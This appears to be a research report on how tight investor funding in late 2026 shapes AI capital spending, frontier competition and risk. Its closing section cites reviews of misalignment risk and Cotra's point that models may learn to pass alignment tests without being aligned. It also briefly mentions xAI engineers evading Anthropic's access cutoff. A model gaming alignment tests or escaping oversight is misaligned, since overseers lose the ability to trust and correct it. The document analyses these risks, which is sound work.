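The developers did not change their 2026 plans in either case. Alphabet confirmed its forecast of about $200 billion in capital expenditure for the year. Gerut gives an expected figure of $300 billion for 2027, and Alphabet's finance chief promised more detail with the next results. However, the company confirmed the forecast before its shares fell, so it could still revise its plans. Its room to do so is limited because it has $1.08 trillion of commitments extending past 2031, according to its quarterly filing (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).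 That is more than five years of capital expenditure at the 2026 rate.

### Microsoft and Meta spent less than expected

The other companies' results are the best evidence that investor pressure works. Two of the four spent less than analysts had forecast, and their shares rose.

| Company | Capital expenditure, July–September | Analysts' forecast | Company's forecast for the year | Shares just after the results |
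|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | – | About $200 billion, unchanged | Down 11% |
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | – | About $220 billion, unchanged | Down 7% |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $50.7 billion | $175 billion for the year to June 2027, possibly now $170 billion | Up 2–3% |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $41 billion | $135–145 billion, previously $130–145 billion | Up 5–7% |

Investors may have been rewarding restraint or strong results, and four companies are too few to tell which. Microsoft and Meta also beat revenue forecasts, while Amazon's results and Alphabet's search business disappointed analysts. The shortfalls are also small, totaling about $12 billion, or less than 6% of what the four companies spent.

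Meta's spending shortfall is probably a delay. The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026) reports that Meta spent a little over $85 billion by the end of September. In July, Meta (2026) forecast $130–145 billion for the year, and in October it raised the bottom of that range without lowering the top. To reach the new range, it has to spend roughly $50–60 billion in the fourth quarter, at least 40% more than in the third. If it does, it will have spent the missing $6 billion a few months late.

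*Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Meta will also shift investment to AI from Reality Labs, its money-losing virtual reality business. Investors asked for cuts to the metaverse in 2022, but Zuckerberg refused. In 2026 he is making some cuts, but Meta will spend the savings on AI.

Microsoft is a better example of discipline. At the end of July, after investors had spent weeks doubting the returns on AI, it cut its spending forecast for the year to June 2027 from $190 billion to $175 billion. 金融界's *微软破局“AI烧钱恐慌”！Q4业绩全线超预期* (2026) reports that Microsoft's shares then rose by more than 8% in after-hours trading, although the company had also just announced its fastest cloud growth in four years. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) notes that Microsoft spent less in the following quarter than its forecast of more than $50 billion.

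Microsoft may since have cut its spending forecast again. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) gives a figure of about $170 billion, but describes it as spending for 2026. If that means the same twelve months as the July forecast, Microsoft has now cut $20 billion, or about a tenth, from its original plan. If it means the calendar year, we can't compare the figure with the July forecast.

Even the July forecast implies that Microsoft's spending will soon fall. The company expects to spend more than $50 billion in the last quarter of 2026:

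$175 billion − $45 billion − $50 billion = $80 billion

That leaves at most about $40 billion for each of the first two quarters of 2027, less than Microsoft spent last quarter. The $170 billion figure would leave about $37 billion for each. No other hyperscaler has published a forecast that implies a fall in spending. Forecasts change, and in 2025 Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more than they had planned at the start of the year.

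Microsoft has also shifted its capital expenditure toward short-lived assets, mostly chips. These made up about 75% of the total in the third quarter, up from half in the same quarter a year earlier, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Since the total grew by 30%, spending on short-lived assets rose from about $17 billion to $34 billion, while spending on longer-lived assets such as buildings fell from about $17 billion to $11 billion. Higher memory prices account for part of the rise. Part of the fall may come from leases, which made up a smaller share of the total than usual and can vary a lot from quarter to quarter.

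财联社 interprets the shift as a preference for equipment that quickly earns revenue, which is what one would expect if investors wanted returns sooner. The company will have more chips to train and run models on in 2027, so the pressure may not slow its AI work in the near future. If it keeps building less, though, it will have fewer places to put new chips in 2028 and 2029.

### Amazon and the plans for 2027

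Amazon was the only one of the four companies to report after Alphabet's shares had fallen. When it reported on the evening of 29 October, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, knew that investors had sold Alphabet's shares that day because Alphabet had spent more than it earned. Amazon's free cash flow over the previous twelve months was negative $42.4 billion, down from positive $14.8 billion a year earlier.

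Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, kept the company's 2026 spending plan at $220 billion despite investor pressure. Amazon had planned to spend $200 billion at the start of the year and added $20 billion in July, according to D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The total includes robots and satellites, but most of it is for data centres. Amazon expects to spend significantly more in 2027, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Jassy said that the company could afford the spending and had to invest to stay ahead.

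Jassy has some grounds for confidence. Amazon (2026) reported that sales at AWS, its cloud division, had grown by 39.3% to an annual rate of $184 billion. AWS also has $578 billion of unfulfilled orders, more than three years of sales at the present rate. Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, or more than two million a year, and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. He expects AWS to grow by at least 40% in each of the next two years. But cloud companies' customers include AI developers that pay their bills partly with investors' money, so some of these orders depend on those investors staying patient.

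Before the late-October results, Melissa Otto, who leads research at the forecasting service Visible Alpha, estimated capital expenditure on technology infrastructure at $404 billion in 2025 and $790 billion in 2026, and expected it to reach $1.2 trillion in 2027. Her 2026 total is higher than the others, perhaps because it covers more companies. On these forecasts, growth would slow from 96% in 2026 to 52% in 2027.

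If a dollar also buys 1.3 times as much computing each year, the amount of computing companies buy grows 2.5-fold in 2026 and doubles in 2027. On a logarithmic scale, growth slows by about a quarter even if investors cut nothing, because spending is now so large that companies can hardly keep doubling it. Any effect of investor pressure would be additional, so the events of October would not account for all of a slowdown in 2027.

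### OpenAI's smaller funding round

OpenAI has no advertising or cloud business large enough to cover its losses, and it had to change its plans. It first sought $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and about a week later it cut the fundraising target to $20 billion. Dina reports that some investors reduced their commitments as AI shares fell, and that OpenAI had by then raised less than half of the original $30 billion. Emirati investors were likely to be the largest backers.

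The lower valuation makes little difference to OpenAI. Raising $20 billion means selling 1.6% of the company at $1.25 trillion, compared with about 1.4% at $1.4 trillion. The smaller round matters more, because it suggests that investors wanted to limit how much they had at stake in OpenAI. If they had objected only to the price, they should have bought more after the 11% discount, but the round shrank by a third. Some may also have been saving money for Anthropic, which published its prospectus in the same week and draws on many of the same investors.

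The missing $10 billion is modest compared with OpenAI's spending. The company lost $12.3 billion from operations in the second quarter, so $10 billion would have covered about two and a half months at that rate. The full $20 billion covers about five. OpenAI can therefore continue for now, but it will have to return to investors in 2027, when it also plans to list its shares.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a July OpenAI presentation that projected about $36 billion of revenue in 2026. OpenAI took in about $12.4 billion in the first half of the year, so it needs nearly $24 billion in the second half to meet that projection. If quarterly revenue stayed at the second quarter's $6.7 billion, the year's total would be about $26 billion. The $10 billion shortfall would equal the amount OpenAI has just cut from its funding round. The same presentation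 projects revenue of $350 billion in 2030, which requires growth of about 77% a year from the 2026 projection.

### More compute, less cash

OpenAI's plans for compute had grown while its investors were becoming more cautious. In February 2026, it told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030, and presented this as a more moderate goal. The July presentation put computing power and infrastructure at $856 billion, 43% more. Some of the increase may come from including infrastructure, since the February figure covered only compute.

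Yet OpenAI expected to use less cash. In May it projected negative free cash flow of about $305 billion for 2026 to 2030, and by July it had lowered that projection to $278 billion. Stan explains that partners finance much of what OpenAI plans to use. A partner borrows to build a data centre and records the construction cost in its own accounts. OpenAI pays rent over the years of the lease, starting when the data centre opens.

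An investor who judged OpenAI's discipline by its free cash flow would have seen a $27 billion improvement while the company's planned use of compute rose by as much as $256 billion. Having partners finance the compute is one of the easiest ways to satisfy a demand for lower cash use without slowing anything down, as long as those partners can borrow.

OpenAI's $856 billion and the hyperscalers' nearly $750 billion measure different things. The hyperscalers' figure covers one year of spending by four companies on assets they will own or lease. OpenAI's covers five years, an average of about $171 billion a year, and much of it is for computing that belongs to others. The figures also overlap, because both include spending on chips that Microsoft buys and rents to OpenAI, so adding them would count some computing twice.

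OpenAI made the larger plan about three months before the October falls. The plan shows that the doubts of early summer hadn't made the company less ambitious, but it isn't evidence of how OpenAI responded to the smaller funding round.

### The data centre in Ohio

One of OpenAI's biggest projects had already become harder to finance in August. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investor SoftBank, is developing a data centre in Ohio for OpenAI with a planned capacity of about 10 gigawatts. Nvidia had proposed to guarantee as much as $250 billion of the financing, but reduced this to less than $120 billion (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*).

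The smaller guarantee covers only the first half of the project, about 5 gigawatts. Per gigawatt, Nvidia's support hardly changed:

before: $250 billion ÷ 10 = $25 billion

after: $120 billion ÷ 5 = $24 billion

Nvidia is still willing to guarantee a data centre for OpenAI at roughly the same scale, but it wants to decide on the second half of its support later. Epoch AI had predicted that investors would scale up in steps like this. This need not cause a delay, because nobody can build 10 gigawatts at once, and SB Energy may not need the second half of the money for years. But if OpenAI's revenue disappoints in the meantime, Nvidia can decline to support 5 gigawatts that it would earlier have been bound to support.

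Shareholders seem to have influenced the decision. Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Patrizio that the risk to Nvidia's balance sheet had made investors very nervous. They put pressure on Nvidia, which has plenty of cash, and this affected its customer. Earlier in August, Nvidia had announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Goldman Sachs and other financial firms to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Those firms could take on some of the risk that Nvidia no longer wants, in which case the data centre would still open with funding from them.

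### How lenders could force a cut

OpenAI's partners and the hyperscalers increasingly depend on debt. The $305 billion of AI-related bonds that the Bank of England cited in its November warning equals about two fifths of the four hyperscalers' capital expenditure for 2026, although the Bank's figure may cover a different set of companies.

Higher interest rates alone would barely affect the hyperscalers. One extra percentage point of interest on $305 billion costs about $3 billion a year, compared with capital expenditure of about $750 billion. They also keep paying the old rate on bonds they have already sold.

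A company that builds data centres mainly with borrowed money is much more exposed to higher interest rates. Suppose it borrows $8 billion for a $10 billion building, and the rent leaves $700 million a year after running costs. At 7% interest, it pays lenders $560 million a year and keeps $140 million. At 9%, it would owe $720 million and lose $20 million a year, so it wouldn't build, even though the tenant wants the computing as much as before.

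That interest rate depends partly on the tenant's finances, because the builder's lender relies on OpenAI, or a similar customer, to pay rent for many years. If OpenAI struggles to raise money from its own investors, the lender will regard the lease as riskier and charge more interest. The builder then needs a higher rent, which increases OpenAI's losses and makes its next funding round harder. A guarantee from Nvidia breaks this loop, so the reduction in August could matter more than the missing $10 billion in October.

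Lenders can also reach a limit without losing confidence in the borrowers. A pension fund that already holds many Alphabet and Meta bonds may refuse to buy more simply because it doesn't want so much of its money in one industry. The companies could sell shares instead, and some already do. Alphabet announced in June that it had raised $84.8 billion of equity, and Business Standard reports that Meta is considering raising $95 billion. Meta would be selling in a weaker market than Alphabet did, but after a 12% fall in its share price, a company needs to issue only about 14% more shares to raise the same amount.

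If AI borrowers began to default, banks and bond funds would probably pull back from all of them at once. That would restrain spending far more effectively than shareholder complaints, because companies would no longer fear being the only one to cut. The Bank of England is concerned about damage to lenders and the wider economy rather than the pace of AI, but the same defaults would slow both the economy and AI. Alphabet sold $28.7 billion of bonds in one quarter, which suggests that lenders weren't close to pulling back from the strongest companies before October.

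### What to watch in 2027

A few weeks of results can show whether companies changed their plans, but not whether AI progress will slow, because any change would take too long to affect new models. Chips take about six months to buy and install, so if a hyperscaler decided in November 2026 to order fewer, the decision would start to affect new models in the second half of 2027 at the earliest. At the current pace, the time horizons of the best models would grow about 12-fold between November 2026 and the end of 2027, mostly using computing power that companies had ordered before the falls.

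OpenAI could show the effects of investor pressure sooner because it rents much of its computing and has less cash in reserve. But if it cut experiments first, outsiders would learn little about those effects from its next few releases.

Companies will publish better evidence during 2027:

| Figure | When to expect it | What would suggest a real cut |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure of the four hyperscalers in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Early 2027 | Well below the $232 billion they have forecast |
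| Alphabet's plan for 2027 | Early 2027 | Far less than $300 billion |
| Amazon's plan for 2027 | Early 2027 | Little or no increase on $220 billion |
| Microsoft's spending from January to June | Spring and summer 2027 | $40 billion a quarter or less, with no rise planned afterwards |
| OpenAI's projected compute bill to 2030 | Its next funding round or its listing | Well below $856 billion |
| Financing for the second half of the Ohio site | No date announced | Nvidia declines and nobody replaces it |

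The plans for 2027 are the most useful of these, because managers will have made them after seeing the October falls. A single quarter of low spending is much less useful, since one late delivery of chips can move several billion dollars from one quarter to the next.

These figures also don't show how much computing each company gives to frontier research. A hyperscaler could meet its spending forecast and rent every new chip to cloud customers, or cut its total spending by a tenth and double the share of computing its own researchers get. The companies don't publish that split. Epoch AI was able to estimate OpenAI's 2024 split because investor documents had become public, so OpenAI's eventual share prospectus may be the next good chance for outsiders to see what the company protects when money is short.

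## Who reaches the frontier when money is tight

In October 2026, OpenAI's investors cut its funding round to about $20 billion. A few weeks later, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in what Parekh (*AI*, 2026) calls the biggest stock market listing ever. Both companies had sought money in the same market, when investors were nervous. This suggests that scarce money might change which developers lead without much changing the pace of AI.

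The frontier is whatever the best model can do, so a developer can fail without holding it back. Suppose five developers each have 100 units of compute and one runs out of money. If a rival takes over its chips, the rival has 200 units and the total is unchanged. Training compute for the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year, so a doubling normally takes about five months. The takeover gives the rival that doubling immediately, so the frontier may even advance faster than if the competitor had survived.

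When one developer gives up chips, a rival can take them over for frontier research only if it can pay for them and has researchers who can use them. If every developer is short of money at once, nobody takes over the chips for frontier research, and progress slows.

### Companies that merge or fail

xAI, which makes the Grok models, merged into Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Its models and data centres went with it, but many of its people had left or were about to. 虎嗅网's *SpaceX与Anthropic和谷歌签署超700亿美元算力租赁协议，年化收入达260亿美元* (2026) counts eight co-founders among the departures. By mid-May, fewer than five people worked on pre-training, down from more than 20 a year earlier.

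SpaceX has kept spending. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter capital expenditure of $19.6 billion, more than the company's revenue of $14.6 billion, though some of that spending went on rockets and satellites. Analysts expected annual capital expenditure to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028. They also expected SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion in 2029, seven times its 2025 level, so the plan depends on lenders willing to wait for repayment.

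SpaceX then bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, for $60 billion. The purchase closed in August (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). Cursor wasn't failing, but it had far fewer chips than its competitors. Cursor says SpaceX's chips will let it build stronger models (Sunil, 2026, *SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of Cursor AI*). The purchase combined SpaceX, which had lost researchers, with a smaller developer that needed computing power.

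Windsurf, a competitor of Cursor, broke up in July 2025 after OpenAI's plan to buy it for about $3 billion collapsed. Google paid $2.4 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hire its chief executive and some of its researchers. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company a few days later.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, was once valued by investors at more than $1 billion but announced its bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the winning bidder for the app, the brand and the AI models, at just over $32 million. Disney is paying $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, traces the winning bidder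 to Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, so the models have probably left frontier development for good.

However, the people who mattered most to the frontier had left Character.AI two years earlier. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion, about 50 times what the bankruptcy auction raised, in a deal that brought back the company's founders. One of them, Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the Transformer, then helped lead work on Google's Gemini models.

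| Company | Staff | Chips | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Many left, the rest joined SpaceX | Went to SpaceX, which rents many of them out | Continue at SpaceX |
| Cursor | Joined SpaceX | Gained access to SpaceX's | Continue at SpaceX |
| Windsurf | Divided between Google and Cognition | Rented | Went to Cognition, with a licence for Google |
| Character.AI | Founders and some researchers joined Google in 2024 | Rented | Sold to an investment firm's company |

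In all four cases, a richer company hired at least some of the staff. A company that rents its chips has none to sell when it fails, but the chips' owner can rent them to another company.

However, these cases are weak evidence about what happens when money is tight. Only Character.AI's bankruptcy came after AI shares began to fall in October, and Dupré attributes it to legal fees and a service that cost more to run than it earned. No company with one of the best models has failed yet. If OpenAI failed, a buyer would need far more money than Google paid for Windsurf's researchers, and competition authorities might object to a purchase by any of the few companies that have that much.

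### Chips built for one developer and rented to another

xAI built its first big data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, to develop Grok. Since May 2026, SpaceX has rented it to Anthropic, a direct competitor. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* puts the number of Nvidia chips there at more than 220,000. Google agreed in June to rent about 110,000 more for $920 million a month, starting in October. SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), states that it was meanwhile training Grok 5 at its newer data centre, Colossus 2.

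A shortage of money wasn't the main reason SpaceX leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX's engineers had trouble using the site. Signals took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than 10 miles away, the network equipment was ageing, and the building held several generations of chips. Training one model on mixed chips is awkward because the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. Anthropic mostly wanted the chips for serving customers, which each group can do separately.

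The rent is high enough to change the kind of business SpaceX's AI division is in. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month, or $3.75 billion a quarter, which is about half of the division's third-quarter revenue of $7.56 billion. Alderson (2026), in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab*, calculates that the two leases would repay the roughly $40 billion cost of the capacity in about 18 months, before running costs. (A REIT is a company that owns property and rents it out.) He thinks Grok's developers may be retreating from the frontier, but also suggests that they had built more capacity than Grok's users needed.

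Investors who want returns sooner would probably approve of such a lease. A developer with a weak model can earn more by renting its chips to a developer with a strong one than by training on them itself, and the stronger developer gets further ahead. Anthropic planned to use the leased chips mainly to run Claude for subscribers. Earlier in the year it had been so short of computing power that it tightened usage limits at busy times, and Alderson credits the lease with ending those restrictions. The extra chips also made it easier for Anthropic to keep other chips for research.

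Either company can also end the lease with 90 days' notice after an initial period of about six months, according to filings cited in IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The contract could be worth as much as $84.5 billion, but after the initial period Anthropic is committed to only $3.75 billion at any time, at the current rent. Musk has described the arrangement as short-term and said he may take the capacity back, in which case the data centre could change users within three months of notice.

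Meta may also start leasing out computing capacity. In July, *Anthropic is in early talks to lease $10 billion in compute* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Anthropic was discussing leasing some of Meta's capacity, and that Meta was building a cloud business to earn money from its AI data centres.

These leases were signed when computing was scarce and tenants had plenty of money. If funding became scarce, lower rents would help developers that still had cash, but they would also remove the reason to build another data center like Colossus. Moving chips between developers can therefore keep the frontier advancing for only a year or two without new chips.

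### Anthropic's share sale

OpenAI knew it was competing with Anthropic for money. Dina reports that OpenAI wanted to finish its funding round before Anthropic listed. It set a deadline of 30 October, expected to have less than $20 billion by then, and planned to let wealthy individuals buy in later. Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Coatue and Founders Fund still intended to invest.

The difference between OpenAI and Anthropic is what one would expect if investors were becoming choosier, because Anthropic had much more revenue and was closer to paying for its own computing. But nobody can show that the $10 billion missing from OpenAI's round went to Anthropic.

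Anthropic's $81 billion would pay the rent on Colossus for more than five years, or pay for all the company's computing for about two years if spending stayed at its third-quarter level of nearly $10 billion. But that spending has been growing fourfold a year, and at that pace the $81 billion would last less than a year. Unless its revenue keeps growing, Anthropic will have to ask investors for money again quite soon.

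The two companies together set out to raise about $100 billion within a few weeks of the worst falls in AI shares. Investors had become more selective, but money for frontier AI as a whole was hardly scarce. A better test would be a quarter in which Anthropic couldn't raise money either.

### Governments as backers

Governments may step in when ordinary investors hesitate. Dina reports that the Emirati backers of OpenAI's round include the state-backed fund MGX, and that the deal would give OpenAI an option to lease new computing capacity in the region. The Emiratis would get a stake in OpenAI and perhaps a well-known tenant for their data centres, while OpenAI would get cash and possibly access to computing capacity that someone else had paid to build.

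Even so, $20 billion is only about 7% of the $278 billion that OpenAI expected in July to use up by 2030. MGX would have to make many such investments to replace private investors. Data centres in the Gulf are also at risk from war. In June, Alderson described OpenAI's planned data centre in the Emirates as under threat from the conflict with Iran, whose drones had already hit other data centres there.

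The United States government supports AI developers partly by buying from them. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI. At the rate it lost money in the second quarter, OpenAI would use up the full $200 million in about a day and a half. The government could pay much more if it regarded a developer as essential to national security, but then it would probably want a say in what the developer built.

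The European Union announced in February 2025 that it would put €20 billion towards several very large AI data centres, with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Each would have less than half as many chips as Colossus 1, and the four largest American hyperscalers together now spend more than €20 billion every two weeks. Public money on this scale can keep a region's researchers supplied with chips, but it can't yet put a new developer at the frontier.

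### Chinese developers after an American bust

A collapse in American funding could also help Chinese developers. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which American AI companies that lose their investors cut staff, raise prices and turn to defence contracts. Customers in poorer countries could then no longer afford American AI, and Chinese companies would offer them cheaper models, often bundled with other digital infrastructure. Once a country had built its services on Chinese AI, switching would be expensive, so China could keep the market even after American companies recovered.

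Chatham House expects Chinese companies to survive a crash better, though not unharmed, because their money comes from more sources, including the state, and because they have concentrated on small, cheap models with practical uses.

Part of Chatham House's argument is out of date. It expected investors to lose faith because language models had reached a plateau, but progress has since sped up. Investors could still lose patience if the models improved and profits didn't follow.

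The argument is also mostly about who sells the most AI, and the company with the most customers may not have the best model. Most of China's leading models are open-weight: their developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as they did recently, a model with a seven-month lead can handle tasks nearly four times as long.

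If a shortage of money halved the speed of the American leaders while Chinese developers continued at full speed, Chinese developers would close a seven-month gap in 14 months. If both slowed equally, the Chinese models would stay seven months behind. Much therefore depends on whether Chinese developers can keep advancing on their own.

Chinese AI companies need investors too. Z.ai and MiniMax listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and a crash in American AI shares would probably frighten their shareholders. The companies also need chips, and the best ones come from Nvidia. In December 2025 the American government decided to allow exports of the H200, a fairly advanced chip, to approved Chinese customers. Chatham House thinks the government might impose new controls after a crash to protect what remained of the American lead.

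Followers also learn from the leaders' published methods and from the models themselves. 虎嗅网 reports that the American company xAI trained its coding model for months on answers from Anthropic's Claude, and that its engineers kept finding ways to use Claude after Anthropic cut off their access. A developer that learns this way slows down when the leader does, because there is less to copy.

Andrew Ng, who runs the venture studio AI Fund, is more optimistic about followers. In *Understanding the AI Bubble*, he calls training infrastructure the riskiest of the big AI investments. He thinks cheaper training leaves the leaders' technology poorly protected, and that they may never earn back their billions if customers switch to open-weight models. If investors came to agree with him, they would stop funding frontier training and followers would soon catch up. But somebody would have to pay for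 a larger training run to go further, and the best methods seem to favour developers with the most compute.

### A race in which teams trade safety for speed

If scarce money leaves fewer developers, AI might be safer because there is less of a race. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability, which is luck as far as the model is concerned, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

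score = capability − safety

The team with the highest score wins. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

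The teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a number *μ*. If *μ* is large, the most capable team usually wins regardless of what it does about safety. If *μ* is small, the teams are so close in capability that being slightly less careful about safety can decide the race.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, *s*, and each has a 1-in-*n* chance of winning. Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. Its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win, so

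gain = ε × s × e ÷ μ

But if the team would have won anyway, it has made a disaster more likely for nothing:

cost = ε ÷ n

Teams keep lowering their safety until the gain no longer exceeds the cost. Setting the two equal gives

s = μ ÷ (e × n)

and the risk of disaster is 1 − *s*. If *μ* is at least *e* × *n*, the teams take full precautions and there is no risk.

With *μ* = 1 and maximum hostility, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2 and the risk is 80%. Armstrong and colleagues also derive formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* still at 1, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

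| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more hostility between them raise the risk in every row. The risk also rises when teams know their own or each other's capabilities, which surprised the researchers. A team that knows it is weak can only hope to win by taking fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, a leader with a close rival has to cut its own precautions to stay ahead.

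There are exceptions. With two moderately hostile teams, the risk is 42% with public knowledge and 56% with private knowledge. More teams can also mean less risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams.

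In *AI arms race*, a LessWrong thread about the model, readers pointed out that the model has no government that could punish a reckless team. One also argued that an AI may need some safety to work at all, so teams would have a commercial reason to provide it. For example, an AI agent that deletes its customers' files would be hard to sell. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge other simplifications, such as assuming that all teams are equally hostile to one another.

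The model also ends at a single finish line, whereas real developers release one AI system after another and can learn from accidents that stop short of disaster. The model is therefore more useful for working out the direction of each change's effect than for its percentages, which aren't forecasts.

### What a shakeout would change

Suppose two of five equally hostile developers run out of money and merge with the others. If the developers have no knowledge of capabilities and *e* = 1, the risk falls from 80% to 67%. This is the best argument that scarce money makes the race safer, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

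But in that version of the model, the risk depends on the number of teams multiplied by their hostility. Five teams with a hostility of 0.5 face a 60% risk, while three teams with a hostility of 1 face a 67% risk. If developers come to believe that losing the next round of the race means losing their funding, they could become hostile enough to cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors.

Some of the deals instead give a company a stake in its rival's success, and so less reason to fear it. SpaceX now earns a large rent from Anthropic, and Alderson notes that Google is both a major shareholder in SpaceX and a tenant. He also mentions the theory that Musk rented chips to Anthropic partly to hurt OpenAI, which Musk was fighting in court. Musk's hostility toward OpenAI may therefore have helped reduce his hostility toward Anthropic.

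A developer that needs money may also have to disclose more about itself. Before they listed, SpaceX and Anthropic both published long prospectuses with details of their computing contracts that competitors could read. In most versions of the model, this disclosure raises the risk. In practice, regulators and the public also learn from it what the companies are doing, but the model includes neither group.

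Three developers would find it easier than five to agree on common precautions. Each pair of companies needs some way to trust each other, and five companies form ten pairs, while three companies form only three. The industry-wide slowdown that Anthropic would be willing to join is therefore easier to arrange in a smaller industry.

However, each remaining company would have more power. Musk already has 84% of the votes at SpaceX. Parekh describes talks about merging it with Tesla, Musk's car company, to form a company worth more than $3 trillion, in which Musk might have about 74% of the votes. Its shareholders could complain about a decision on AI safety but could not overrule him. Customers and governments that disliked the decision would also have fewer other developers to turn to, and researchers who objected would have fewer places to work.

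Armstrong and colleagues don't count any of this as a harm, because in their model an AI that does what its owner wants is a success. People outside the race may disagree, depending on who the owner is. If we take the first row of the table literally, a working AI is two and a half times as likely with two very hostile teams as with five. The smaller field would still be worse for everyone else if a working AI were worth less than 40% as much to them with two companies in the race as with five. People who mainly fear accidents will think that unlikely, but people who mainly fear a permanent concentration of power may not.

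## Whether a slowdown caused by lack of money lowers risk

If investors hold back and the most capable models arrive a year or two later than they otherwise would, safety researchers and lawmakers would have extra time, even though nobody chose the delay for safety's sake. How much that time helps depends on whether they can still afford to use it and how much of it they lose when investors return.

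### More time while models are still too weak

The best reason to value slower progress is that today's models seem fairly safe mainly because their capabilities are limited. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR agreed with Anthropic that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", where misalignment means a model pursuing goals that its developer didn't intend.

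A misaligned model causes a catastrophe only if it is able to cause one, is inclined to, and gets past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that all three are unlikely. METR's reviewers put most of their trust in the models' limited abilities, but that protection weakens as models improve. Time horizons grow about 2.5-fold between mid-July and early December at the current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, but would grow only 1.6-fold at half that pace.

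The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had far more data for a second assessment, on the risk that AI speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for early warning. If so, a year's delay now is worth more than a year's delay in 2023 would have been.

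With slower progress, safety researchers and lawmakers could work on each generation of models for longer. Safety researchers could use the time. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that they have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. When a model does well on a developer's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has only taught it to pass them. Lawmakers are also slow, and a law drafted for one generation of models may take effect when companies are already selling the next.

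However, if nobody does safety research during the delay, the same models will arrive later with the same problems. Safety researchers also use AI, so weaker models slow their work too. But some of what they need, such as agreement on what counts as good evidence, depends more on people than on models.

### A crash as a political opening

Some campaigners hope that a crash would weaken AI companies politically as well as slow them down. Remmelt (2025) argues in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that executives would be distracted and short of money, journalists would criticize them, and the public would be angry about the waste. For a short period, groups that want to restrict AI could then win limits that the industry would normally defeat.

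An October 2024 forum post making the same case named some of those limits: caps on compute, bans on collecting training data without permission, protections for workers, and liability for harmful products. Its author admitted that rules aimed at the most powerful future systems would be harder to pass because the public would no longer believe in such systems. The author therefore proposed building a coalition of artists, environmentalists, workers and others who want to restrain AI companies for their own reasons.

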